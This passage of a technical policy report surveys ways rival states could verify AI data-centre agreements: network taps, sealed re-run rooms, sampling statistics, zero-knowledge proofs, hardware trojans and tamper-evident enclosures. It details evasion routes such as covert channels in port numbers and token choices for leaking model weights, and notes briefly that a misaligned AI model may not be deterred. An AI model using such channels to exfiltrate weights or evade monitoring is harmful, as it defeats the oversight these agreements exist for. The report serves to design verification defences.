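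The verifier's list of accelerators also has to include the processors, and the verifier has to reject reports from any chip not on the list. Location checks between visits give some warning if a registered machine leaves the area. When researchers disclose a new flaw, reports from the affected firmware have to count as no result until the prover installs the fix. If more than ten days without a result in a year trigger an inspection, the prover would have ten days to update 1,250 servers to avoid one.

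Even a valid attestation should be only one of several sources of evidence. A forged log for models that serve customers would also have to match the uplink device's records and the re-run samples. For ten accelerators that serve only staff, the attestation result is only as reliable as the control over the racks.

A domestic regulator could meet these conditions if the law let it post guards and inspect servers, and if it trusted the chip maker to be honest. Two rival states could guard the racks together, but the chip maker would probably still be under the authority of one of them.

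## Checking a data centre from outside its computers

Cankaya's working paper describes a design that doesn't require rival states to rely on the chip maker. The design treats every computer the prover owns as untrustworthy, records what goes into and out of the accelerators, and re-runs random samples of the work on other machines. Each side relies only on computers from its own suppliers, and the two sides share only optical parts simple enough for both to inspect.

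### One request, from arrival to verdict

Suppose a customer of the example data centre sends a question to approved model A. The accelerators are arranged in about 40 groups of 256. Data can enter or leave a group only over a link with a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable.

1. Capture: the question arrives over the link and the answer leaves over it. The tap copies both, mixed with other customers' requests, file transfers and administrators' commands, and can't tell them apart.
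2. Fingerprint: the tap hashes the traffic in blocks and sends out only the hashes. It is a fixed circuit without software, so an attacker has no program to change.
3. Two copies: an optical splitter delivers the hashes to the verifier and the prover, and both store them. The prover also hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
4. Storage: the prover keeps the traffic itself and a manifest, which lists the blocks that belong to each request.
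5. Challenge: days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed room in the prover's building.
6. Evidence: the prover sends the matching traffic into the room, with the model's weights and the settings of the original run.
7. Re-run: the room holds at least three computer systems from different suppliers, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party. Each system checks the traffic against the hashes, runs the question through model A again, compares the answers and looks for the model on the approved list.
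8. Verdict: the systems compare their conclusions. If they agree, a short message leaves the room, and a splitter shows it to both sides.

If the prover can't produce traffic that matches the hash, it fails the check outright. If the re-run gives a different answer, or the systems in the room disagree, the parties have to investigate, because a fault could be the cause.

The prover commits to its traffic before it knows which blocks the verifier will pick. Suppose it secretly answers a customer with an unapproved model, B. If the verifier later picks that answer, the prover has to claim that an approved model, say A, wrote it, and three computers will run A. Model A would almost certainly have written something else. The tap also hashed the question, so the prover can't claim that the customer asked A to repeat B's text.

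In the domestic version of the monitor, the uplink device misses an unapproved model that answers only staff inside the building. Placing taps around groups of accelerators, as well as at the edge of the building, closes part of this gap, because the model's answers then have to cross a tapped boundary to reach the staff.

### Parts that both sides can inspect

Cankaya rules out a processor that both states would trust, because there is no accepted way to prove that a chip has no hidden function. He relies instead on components whose workings an inspector can see.

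A fibre splitter is two strands of glass with their cores fused together, so that light entering one strand leaves through both. It has no electronics, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. The splitter on the tap's output prevents the verifier's equipment from sending out anything the prover can't see. Cankaya wants these parts to be easy to swap, so that either side can take one to a laboratory at short notice.

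A data diode is a link that physically lets data pass in only one direction. It can have a laser but no light detector at the sending end, a detector but no laser at the receiving end, and between them an optical isolator, which blocks light travelling backwards. On the verifier's line into the sealed room, it prevents secrets from leaving along the same fibre. The prover can add splitters on either side of the isolator to watch for light moving the wrong way.

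A splitter copies the light, but the prover may not notice a message hidden in the light's exact timing or wavelength. The prover therefore adds a converter, which turns the light into an electrical signal and then emits fresh light on its own schedule, passing on the agreed bits without the hidden signals. Unlike a splitter, a converter contains electronics, and the verifier has no reason to trust the prover's converter. So another splitter returns a copy of the converter's output to the verifier's device, which compares it with what the device sent.

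The sealed room is the most sensitive place for the prover, because the verifier's programmable computers handle model weights there and even a few leaked bits could matter. But it may need only three racks, so it would be much easier to guard than the whole data centre.

Re-running a large model takes powerful accelerators, and a state may have none that it made itself. Cankaya divides the work between a small computer that the state trusts and an accelerator that it doesn't. The small computer gives the accelerator the inputs but not the answer the prover claimed, so the accelerator can't match that answer without doing the calculation.

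### The Secure Gateway Device

Ordinary network traffic has many places to hide a message. When a program opens a connection, for example, it chooses a port number, which the other end uses to address its reply. The choice between 5000 and 5001 can convey one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day, enough for well over a million words of English. A small team could hold long conversations with an unapproved model through a channel of that size.

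Cankaya and colleagues presented the Secure Gateway Device at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. It is designed to remove such messages as well as record the traffic. The device overwrites port numbers and other free fields with random values, holds the packets briefly, releases them on a fixed schedule and hashes their contents. Whoever chose the random values could use them to send messages, so each side supplies its own generator. Each generator commits to a number before revealing it, and the device combines the two numbers, so neither side can control the result. Both sides can check through splitters that the device used it.

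The hashes also need protection against guessing. Chat services often send an answer one token at a time, and a model may have only about 200,000 tokens to choose from, so the verifier could hash them all and find the match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could guess any plausible passage of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing about 100 messages together.

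Storage is cheap compared with the accelerators, but not compared with the monitor's budget. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 accelerators would produce up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, which would fill about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. The example data centre would need a tenth of that, which would use up most of the $3 million allowance. But the estimate assumes that the prover stores 200 bytes of packaging with every token, and a token takes less than three bytes. A prover that kept only the tokens and rebuilt the packaging when challenged would need a few percent of the space.

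The largest remaining channel is the model's choice of words. If the re-run tolerates small differences, a prover can hide about 0.1 bits in each token. The example data centre, generating 2,000 tokens a second on each accelerator, could leak 2 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in 46 days. Exact re-running would close this channel. In principle, the device could also close it by adding just enough noise to the model's token probabilities to mask the small differences.

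Nobody has built the device yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could demonstrate it in a few months. The German stock exchange already uses 60 similar devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. Because all traffic passes through the device, a failure could cause an outage, which the example monitor's requirements rule out. The parties would have to weigh that risk against the hidden channels that passive splitters leave open.

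### Outside links are cheap to tap, inside links are not

Very little data leaves an AI data centre compared with what moves inside it. Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, calculates that a group of 256 accelerators serving a chatbot sends out about 0.77 gigabits a second, which an inexpensive network card can handle. A data centre with 200,000 accelerators would send about 600 gigabits a second. Even if other traffic made the total 100 times larger, the taps would need about 150 programmable chips and 300 optical transceivers, at a cost of $885,000. That is less than 0.01% of the roughly $9.3 billion cost of xAI's Colossus 1, the data centre used for comparison. In proportion, the example data centre would need $44,000 worth of parts, excluding the sealed room, the guards and the engineering.

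Taps on the links inside the cluster would record much more, including the intermediate results that accelerators exchange during training. But an H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with its neighbours, more than two million times its share of the chatbot traffic. Nobody can store that much, so the verifier would have to sample it. Delays are also more harmful here, because the accelerators work in step. The tap hardware for copper cables adds about 60 billionths of a second at every link, and usually more at the highest speeds.

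Copper is the main obstacle to tapping a data centre's network, because it carries most of the traffic within a rack and an inspector can't passively split an electrical signal the way one can split light. Cankaya sees two ways to tap copper, with a modified switch chip or a modified signal booster. Both need the manufacturer's help and at least a year of preparation. A splitter on an optical link weakens the light, and engineers are still testing whether enough remains for the link to work at the highest speeds. Cankaya estimates that tapping the optical links between accelerators would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of the data centre's cost.

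The ten hidden accelerators would all fit in one 72-accelerator rack, where they could exchange data over copper without crossing a tap. Google's groups can exceed 9,000 TPUs, so a whole training run might finish inside one group. The links to the storage drives are a better second place to tap. Tapping them would cost about 0.3% to 0.5%, and model files cross them when a machine loads a model, the event the example monitor most needs to record.

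Attestation can interfere with taps. When confidential computing encrypts a link, the tap hashes the encrypted data. The prover can normally hand over the keys in the sealed room, but not if they exist only inside a trusted execution environment that the prover can't open. The parties would have to solve this problem before combining the two methods.

### How many samples are enough

If a share p of the records is false, one random check misses the false ones with probability 1 − p. All of k independent checks miss them with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1% and k = 3,000, the checks all miss with probability 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, and the verifier catches the prover 95% of the time. Cankaya gives these values:

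| Random checks | Chance of detection if 1% of records are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% |

The size of the data centre doesn't appear in the formula. At the rate Cankaya assumes for a large fleet, the example data centre would serve about 850 million requests a day, so 3,000 daily checks would cover one in 280,000. If 0.1% of the records were false every day for a week, the chance that the checks found none of them would be less than one in a billion. *If you can't trust, then verify* (2026), an account of Cankaya's design for general readers, summarises the arithmetic in a simple rule that after n clean checks, the verifier can be 95% sure that less than 3/n of the traffic breaks the rules.

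The same formula gives a cheater's risk of being caught. If the verifier checks each item with probability p and k items break the rule, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A prover who sends 3,000 forbidden answers past a verifier who checks one in 1,000 has a 95% chance of being caught, but one who sends only ten has a 99% chance of escaping. Sampling therefore deters large-scale cheating but does little against a rare, valuable violation.

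The checks need little computing power. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* estimates that 3,200 re-runs of a typical request, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time, would take 3.8 × 10^18 operations. Three current server processors could do this in a day. Imitating an accelerator's rounding in software multiplies the work by at least ten, so it would take about 30 processors or more.

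### Objections and replies

When Cankaya posted *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute* on the forum LessWrong, the sharpest criticism was of exact re-running. One reader argued that every layer of software would have to behave identically each time, and that any update could break this. Developers would then have to freeze their tools, the reader said, and serious work would move to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that identical results under fixed conditions are already normal when running finished models.

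The evidence supports him on that point. The emulator in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* predicted 71 million intermediate values in one part of a small model without error. The tests found one source of true randomness, a type of addition whose order depends on timing inside the chip. Only a few ways of compressing a model trigger it. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a study of software that turns text into lists of numbers for search, also found that repeated runs matched exactly. Results changed slightly with the number of inputs processed together and the type of processor, both of which the monitor's log already has to record.

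The emulator has not yet reproduced a mixture-of-experts model, the design most frontier developers use, though such models gave identical results in repeated runs on real accelerators. Another approach is to avoid rounding differences altogether. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports bit-identical results on an ordinary processor and a GPU, because whole-number sums come out the same in any order. But it doesn't claim to match the speed of the best conventional software, and a developer would have to adopt the new arithmetic.

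The critic conceded the point for finished models but not for training, where additions in random order are more common and each step depends on the one before. Cankaya agrees that training is different and suggests starting with finished models. So the example monitor's taps can't yet confirm what a declared training run did.

A second difficulty is that a verifier can't always recompute the bytes leaving a group from the bytes that entered it, because links also carry remote logins, scheduling messages and temperature readings. Cankaya leaves open how much of this traffic developers could make reproducible. He and his colleagues would set rules to limit the rest, and the verifier could check later that these were followed because the tap has hashed the traffic. Incoming traffic is harder to limit, since customers can type or upload anything, and a prover could hide instructions among their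 requests.

A prover could also run a large secret project inside a group and send out only a one-page result. Cankaya and colleagues accept that some slow hidden channel will always survive, so the verifier needs other evidence about work that stays inside the group. One option is a memory challenge, in which the verifier fills all the group's memory with random data, leaving no room there for an unapproved model. The verifier then asks for random pieces of the data and times the replies. A server reads its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 millionths of a second, while fetching the data from another server adds one or two millionths of a second. However, wiping a group's memory takes tens of minutes, and nobody has yet shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's over a data centre's network.

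Another option is compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the hardware could do. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), explain that the data centre's operator would have to argue that too few chip hours are left unverified to allow a violation. They consider this hard to establish, and call a data centre that all sides trust "a tall order". Cankaya's sealed room does not require a trusted data centre, but it still requires accounting for the chip hours.

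False alarms are less of a problem for the example monitor than for monitors with more ambitious rules. Other readers on LessWrong objected that AI programs looking for forbidden uses would flag many innocent requests, among which a cheater could hide. The example monitor only checks whether a model is on a list, which takes no judgement. Another reader pointed out that deterrence may not work on a misaligned AI model. Even then, the model could not alter hashes that the verifier already holds, so the record would survive.

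The taps cannot detect undeclared data centres. When a reader raised this, Cankaya agreed that it was a very important problem but treated it as out of scope, since he thinks the answers are more political than technical. For training spread over several declared sites, he suggests treating each site separately and sampling the links between them.

Finally, someone has to guard the buildings, because a single unrecorded cable or radio link would defeat the taps. Cankaya assumes that the parties continuously watch the perimeter, the tap cables and everyone who enters, with sensors for radio and sound. He recommends radio jammers and power-line filters, and aims to keep hidden channels below the kilobit-per-second range. At one kilobit a second, stealing a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years, but the channel could still carry 10 megabytes of text a day. *If you can't trust, then verify*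 cites a precedent for such guarding, in which American inspectors spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying any container large enough for a banned missile, while Russian inspectors did the same in Utah.

### Proofs instead of a sealed room

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation gave a stated result without revealing the secret inputs. The prover would generate the proof on its own machines, and the verifier could check it anywhere. The verifier's equipment would never handle weights or customers' data, so the parties would not need the sealed room. They would still need the taps, because the proof has to refer to hashes of the data that actually left the accelerators.

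Cankaya keeps these proofs as his second plan because they take so much computation. The best-known system for language models, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 18 days to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, plus 23 days to prepare the commitments. The estimates differ mostly because the longer one assumes a separate proof for every token, while Cankaya's verifier checks finished answers, so one pass can cover the whole text.

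By Cankaya's figures, 3,000 proofs a day would keep 28 accelerators busy, or 0.28% of the example data centre. A model 100 times larger would need 280 accelerators if the computation per proof keeps growing with the square root of the model's size, which nobody has tested at that scale. At $30,000 each, they would cost $8.4 million, nearly three times the monitor's budget. A verifier that only needed to detect 1% cheating could check the larger model with 300 proofs a day and 28 accelerators.

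Faster methods give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares its method with zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. zkLLM took 388 seconds to produce a proof, while the new method committed to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds. But the new method's proof contains some of the model's weights and intermediate values, so a developer is unlikely to want to send it to a rival. Most proof systems also convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, so the proved calculation differs slightly from the accelerators' calculation, and its output may not match the tap's hash.

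Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a proof that covers the accelerators' actual arithmetic, including rounding. The developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the training procedure. During training, taps hash the traffic between servers, and the accelerators hash their intermediate results. An auditor then picks a step, and the developer recomputes it and proves that a random selection of its entries is correct. By the same sampling formula, checking 4,605 entries would miss an error affecting 1% of the step's entries with a probability of about 10^−20.

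They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training. Baker and colleagues had reported an earlier estimate of a 500,000-fold overhead. Even 2% of the cost of a $300 million data centre would be $6 million, twice the example monitor's budget. The proposal doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or traffic between accelerators in the same server, and its taps have to go on the fast links inside the cluster. A working demonstration would take about three years and depends on solving 13 open problems. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues considered the riskiest of these to be a proof of the backward pass, the part of training that works out how to adjust the weights. By October, *zkLLMPoT* (2026) had proposed a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models.

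## Trusting the hardware

Under Cankaya's design, rival states don't have to share a chip, but each still has to trust the chips it brings into the sealed room. Attestation and the proposed guarantee processor also depend on chips. A party can rely on a chip only if the factory made what the design describes and nobody has altered it since. An attacker at the factory can change thousands of chips at once but often doesn't know where they will end up, while an attacker in the prover's building can choose the machine but has to open machines one at a time.

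### Why a finished chip is hard to check

A chip's designers send the factory a layout, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire. The factory turns the layout into masks, the stencils from which it prints each layer. The buyer receives the finished chip in an opaque package, which in the case of NVIDIA's H100 contains 80 billion transistors. Buyers can feed a chip inputs and check the answers, but they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 of them, so practical testing will almost certainly miss a flaw that appears for only one.

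A hardware trojan is a malicious change of this kind. It could, for example, act as a kill switch or leak information, according to slides by Puschner and colleagues. The obvious way to build one is to add or replace circuits, which an inspector with a good microscope might notice.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) describes a way to tamper with a chip without adding any circuit. Chip makers mix small amounts of other elements, called dopants, into silicon to control how it conducts. By changing the type of dopant in a few existing transistors, an attacker can make them behave differently without changing the wiring. The altered circuit "appears legitimate on all wiring layers", according to the researchers, as quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*. Comparing it with a "golden chip", a sample known to be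 good, doesn't expose the change either.

The researchers tried the method on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors, a good target because processors make keys from random numbers. If a doctored generator lets an attacker who knows the trick predict all but 32 bits of a 128-bit key, the attacker has only about 4.3 billion keys to try, which a laptop can do quickly. Ordinary statistical tests will not detect the tampering if the generator scrambles its output before releasing it. In the example monitor, the key that signs the log would come from such a generator, so the attacker could forge log entries.

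The danger should not be overstated. Becker and colleagues wrote in 2014 that nobody had reported a hardware trojan in practice, and they claimed only that their method resists most detection techniques. The attacker also needs access to the layout or the masks.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, warns of simpler attacks in which someone tampers with cables, cooling or power equipment before installation. It recommends that Western governments find out which data-centre components come from China and move their production elsewhere. A Chinese verifier could reasonably want to avoid Western components.

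### Five defences at the factory

An open design lets anyone read the description from which the factory's layout is produced. Rival experts can search it for mistakes and deliberate weaknesses, which is much harder with the proprietary designs of today's accelerators. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a small security processor that can serve as a machine's root of trust, and the company Tropic Square works on open security chips. Gloria Z notes that some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks. However, an open design does not show what the factory made.

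An open design also doesn't stop the supplier from keeping copies of the chips' private keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party watching the manufacture publish its own table of the chips' public keys, so that outsiders can compare the tables. The comparison would expose a key that somebody added or swapped later, but not a secret copy of a genuine private key.

A trusted factory is one whose staff, masks and shipments a government controls or vets. This makes it harder to alter the masks or divert outgoing chips. Cankaya mentions that air-defence communication networks use chips from hardened supply chains. But rival states suspect each other's trusted factories, and few states have a choice of factory. Ansari counts fewer than two dozen plants in 2023 that could make chips with features below 14 nanometres. Cankaya expects that satisfying one country's security agencies would take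 years even for a small part, such as the signal processor in a network tap's optical receiver.

The buyer can also use a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of general-purpose blocks that the buyer connects after purchase. The factory can't know which blocks will hold the signing key, so it has trouble planting a trojan in the right place. Petrie and Aarne add that the regular grid should be easier to inspect, and that the buyer can load different arrangements of the same logic, which makes many trojans impractical. A trojan in the fixed parts, such as the circuits that load the configuration, would still affect every unit. FPGAs are also much slower than dedicated chips, so they suit a device that hashes traffic but can't replace an accelerator.

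Inspectors can open some chips and compare them with the layout. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2022), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested this on real chips from four generations of manufacturing. One team introduced small differences between the chips and their design files, and another looked for them with a scanning electron microscope. According to Electronics For You, the searchers found every change on the chips with 90-, 65- and 40-nanometre features. They missed some at 28 nanometres, where a speck of dirt could hide a whole row of cells (the small building blocks of a chip's logic). One of them, Steffen Becker, said he hoped machine learning and cleaner images would close this gap (innovations-report, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*).

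The searchers also raised about 500 false alarms in more than 1.5 million cells, or one in 3,000. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce about 330,000 false alarms for people to check by hand. Leading accelerators also have much finer features than any chip in the test. The method is far more promising for the monitor's own chips, which can be small and made with an older manufacturing process. It is a weak defence against altered dopants because it compares the visible shapes of cells.

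The remaining defence is to design for the possibility that any one chip is bad. Petrie and Aarne describe three guarantee processors from different makers that run the same instructions and decide by majority. The vote catches a chip that gives a wrong answer, as long as the other two don't share its flaw. It doesn't catch a chip that gives right answers while leaking secrets, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single compromised processor might sabotage the accelerator.

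Cankaya's sealed room applies the same principle to whole computers, but the research he cites tested less diverse hardware than the design needs. The prototype of SAFER PATH, a scheme for running a program across untrusted processors under a small trusted controller, consisted of 30 identical cores on one FPGA. Verde obtained bit-identical language model outputs on several accelerators, all from NVIDIA.

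### How many chips to open

Opening a chip destroys it, so inspectors have to rely on a random sample. Suppose somebody has replaced 100 of the data centre's 10,000 accelerators, or 1%, with altered ones, and that inspectors always recognise an altered chip when they open it. The first chip they open is genuine with probability 9,900/10,000, the second with probability 9,899/9,999 if the first was genuine, and so on. The chance that every chip in the sample is genuine is the product of these fractions. It first drops below 5% at 294 chips, so inspectors need to open 294 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. The formula for independent checks, which works well for log entries, gives 299 because it keeps the chance of drawing an altered chip at 1%, when that chance rises slightly with each genuine chip opened.

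At $30,000 each, the 294 accelerators would cost $8.8 million, nearly three times the monitor's whole budget. Smaller substitutions cost far more to find:

| Altered accelerators among 10,000 | Number to open for 95% confidence | Cost of the destroyed accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 294 | $8.8 million |
| 10 (0.1%) | about 2,590 | $78 million |
| 1 | 9,500 | $285 million |

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors recognise only half of the altered chips they open, they need to open about 600 chips to detect the tampering. They also have to choose the sample themselves after delivery, because otherwise the supplier could supply only genuine chips for inspection.

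These numbers apply to an attacker who swaps a few chips. A factory that alters its masks changes every chip it prints from them, so inspectors need to open only one if they can see the change. A careful attacker therefore has to either make a nearly invisible change to every chip or make a cruder change to very few.

Sampling is more practical for the monitor's own cheap parts, because the parties can order many more than they need. Suppose they buy 1,000 chips for the 40 network taps, install 40 at random and open the other 960. A single altered chip would have a 4% chance of being installed unexamined. Opening the chips would mostly take microscope time, and the parties could open fewer if they accepted a higher chance of missing an altered chip.

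### Noticing that somebody has opened a machine

Inspecting hardware at delivery does not show whether someone tampers with it later. Shaygan Tabar, Kortz and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, distinguish three kinds of protection. Tamper evidence leaves traces for an inspector to find later, tamper resistance makes access slow and expensive, and tamper detection uses sensors to trigger a response, typically wiping the keys. Petrie and Aarne think that tamper evidence is enough for a system that only reports, like the example monitor.

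The simplest form of tamper evidence is a seal, such as a numbered tag or a strip that breaks when somebody opens the case. Its value depends on regular checks and on attackers being unable to copy it or remove it intact. Petrie and Aarne note that people have apparently defeated some Cold War seals, but think that doing so across a large part of a data centre without being noticed would be difficult.

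That is less reassuring for the example monitor, because hiding ten accelerators takes only two of the 1,250 servers. If inspectors checked 60 servers on each visit, they would have a 9% chance of including at least one of those two. But checking a seal doesn't destroy anything, so they could check all 1,250, which would take about 21 hours at one minute each. If they found a broken seal, they could also review camera footage, which most data centres already record.

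An enclosure with sensors can act before an inspector arrives. One common design embeds a thin conducting track in the walls and measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, abnormal voltage and rapid temperature changes, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. When a sensor trips, the enclosure wipes its keys. Petrie and Aarne also describe ways to disable the accelerator permanently, which make sense for a system that enforces rules. The example monitor must never stop a job, so it could wipe only its own signing key and leave the accelerator running, and that day's report would be "no result".

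Heat makes accelerators harder to enclose than small security modules. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, and air cooling needs openings in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest metal-coated foam that lets air through but blocks any straight path for a tool, or a closed liquid loop that passes its heat to another loop at the enclosure wall.

Repairs are the other difficulty. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. Some faults can be fixed without opening a server, but technicians would still need to open some enclosures regularly, and an attacker could disguise tampering as maintenance. Larger enclosures with spare accelerators inside would need to be opened less often, but an attacker who got into one would reach more machines.

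### Keys that depend on the wall

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns tiny manufacturing differences into a fingerprint. No two chips or conducting tracks have exactly the same electrical properties, so a device can measure its own and derive a key from them instead of storing one. The common version uses memory cells on the chip and doesn't protect anything around it. The version relevant here measures the enclosure itself. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that data encrypted with such a key is accessible only while the enclosure is intact. Drilling into the wall changes the measurements, so the device can no longer derive the key.

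This needs no battery, but Petrie and Aarne point out several limits. Deriving the key may take seconds, whereas active sensors can respond in milliseconds, so a fast attack could succeed before the device responds. While in use, the key passes through ordinary circuits, where a probe might read it. The designer must therefore place those circuits so that an attacker cannot reach them without destroying the wall's measurements.

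Storing a key in the usual way is also risky. *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security*, a bunnie studios post about an open hardware device, calls tamper resistance "a largely unsolved problem". It estimates that a laboratory with a few million dollars of equipment has a good chance of extracting a key from almost any permanent storage. Once the laboratory has found where a chip model keeps its keys, extracting them from each further chip costs roughly $10,000. If that applied to the example data centre, the prover could take the keys from two servers for about $20,000 after the initial research.

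### The four physical levels of FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for modules that hold cryptographic keys. Its physical requirements rise in four levels.

| Level | Main physical requirement | What an attacker faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | No special obstacle |
| 2 | Opaque covering, with seals, coatings or locks that show tampering | Can get in, but should leave traces |
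| 3 | Strong enclosure that wipes secret keys when somebody opens a cover or door | Has to find a way in that avoids the covers |
| 4 | Sensors on every side that wipe the keys at any penetration, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage | Has to defeat the sensors before they respond |

The module that signs the example monitor's reports would need to meet at least level 3 if the prover has unsupervised access to it. Level 4 fits better because the prover has months to find a way around the covers.

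In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though researchers had extracted a key from an older IBM model through flaws in its commands, without opening the case. The makers publish little about their defences, and it is unclear how well the devices would withstand an attack by a state. A level 4 rating also covers only the module, so a signing key could be safe while the accelerator next to it is unprotected.

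### What the recent tests covered

The most detailed recent test used a desktop computer. Radio waves inside a closed metal case produce a pattern of echoes that depends on everything in the case. Shaygan Tabar and colleagues put two antennas in a working PC and had a robot push a needle 0.3 millimetres thick through each of 250 holes in the lid. The system detected every insertion when it used signals across 7 gigahertz of radio spectrum. The researchers had set the alarm threshold so that none of their measurements without a needle would trigger it.

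A signal that wide can interfere with other radio services. With a signal only 20 megahertz wide, the system missed 77% of the needles even at a favourable frequency. The researchers then added a panel of 64 small adjustable reflectors. They report that the panel makes the narrow signal usable and copes better with moving fans. It also makes rehearsal on a replica, which a state would certainly attempt, less useful because the attacker doesn't know the current settings. But the measuring instrument stood outside the case, and the test used a desktop PC, which has far less heat and airflow than a server with eight accelerators.

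Work on AI hardware is at an earlier stage. BSides Las Vegas' *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (2025) describes attempts to destroy an NVIDIA P100, an older accelerator, in response to tampering. The results were mixed, with some arrangements leaving the chip intact, and the experiments included no sensor or enclosure. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement by jonathan h on the forum LessWrong, but the advertisement is not evidence that they work.

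Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing tamper-evident methods to data-centre accelerators would take two to ten person-years. They want an outside team to attack the result under realistic conditions, including routine maintenance. Until then, the evidence for enclosures on accelerators comes mostly from much smaller and cooler devices.

### Whether rival states can trust a chip

Gloria Z thinks open hardware is the right approach, even for agreements between states. She compares it to cryptographic algorithms and the Linux kernel, which rivals all rely on because each can examine the code. Petrie and Aarne would combine an open guarantee processor with scans of random samples, an enclosure, inspections and whistleblowers. Like Cankaya, they aim for deterrence, not perfect security. Ansari proposes a similar standard, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors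 try to make cheating detectable rather than impossible.

Petrie and Aarne expect that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is unknown. They also warn that a state might help design the chip or the enclosure and plant a subtle flaw, such as a vulnerability to one kind of laser.

Cankaya recommends that researchers give mutually trusted processors a very low priority. Besides the problem of hidden functions, he points out that nuclear inspection specialists tried for three decades to build jointly trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He thinks full assurance against tampering by a state with unknown capabilities is unlikely soon, if ever. He would therefore rely on guarding the devices and on the cross-checks in the sealed room, with seals and PUFs only as additional protection.

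Both camps want random inspections and expect a determined state to defeat any single barrier. They differ over how much to trust a chip when nobody is watching it. For a monitor that rival states want within a year or two, Cankaya has the better case, because nobody can yet buy a tested enclosure for an accelerator. His argument against longer-term research is weaker. Guards and network taps can't monitor the data that ten accelerators exchange inside a rack, which is where a trustworthy chip would help most.

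A blind contest could show whether inspection is good enough. Laboratories from rival states would plant changes in an open design, including changes to the dopants, and try to find each other's. If they found nearly all of the changes, with few false alarms, in chips made by the same process as the real guarantee processor, Cankaya's main objection would be much weaker. If every well-equipped laboratory missed a change, advocates of open chips would have to concede that publishing the design and inspecting samples can't establish trust between states.

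Enclosures need a similar trial, in which teams with state-level budgets spend a year trying to get into a working accelerator server. If they found a cheap, repeatable way in, that would count heavily against relying on enclosures. False alarms matter too. Even if each of the 1,250 servers had only one every 100 years, the data centre would have about 12 a year. If these each turned a day's report into "no result", they alone would exceed the ten days that trigger an inspection.

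Guarding should get the same scrutiny. In a guarded data centre with taps on its links, a test team could try to swap a circuit board and run ten accelerators' worth of undeclared work. If the guards and taps caught the team every time, a trusted chip would add little. Otherwise, the verifier would need something it could trust inside the racks, however long that took to build.

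## Writing software that can be proved correct

Even a flawless chip will run a faulty program. Attestation lets the verifier identify the example monitor's software, but someone still has to establish that the software does its job. Testing covers only the inputs testers try, and an attacker needs just one they missed. Formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, covers every input. Until recently it was too expensive for all but very small programs.

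### Splitting the monitor in two

*seL4* (Heiser, 2026) cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines, so they probably contain thousands of bugs. At the same rate, a 5,000-line program would contain five to 15, which is still too many for a monitor that has to withstand attacks by a state. However, a program of that size is short enough to prove correct. Heiser adds that the effort of proof grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification a tenth as long takes about a hundredth of the work.

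The software that re-runs models is far too large to prove, so the proof should cover only the small computer that each side trusts in Cankaya's sealed room, not the untrusted machine that does the re-running. For the example monitor, the two could divide the jobs like this:

| Job | Part | What a hostile version could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hash the traffic and model files, and compare the hashes with the taps' records and the approved list | Trusted | Pass an unapproved model |
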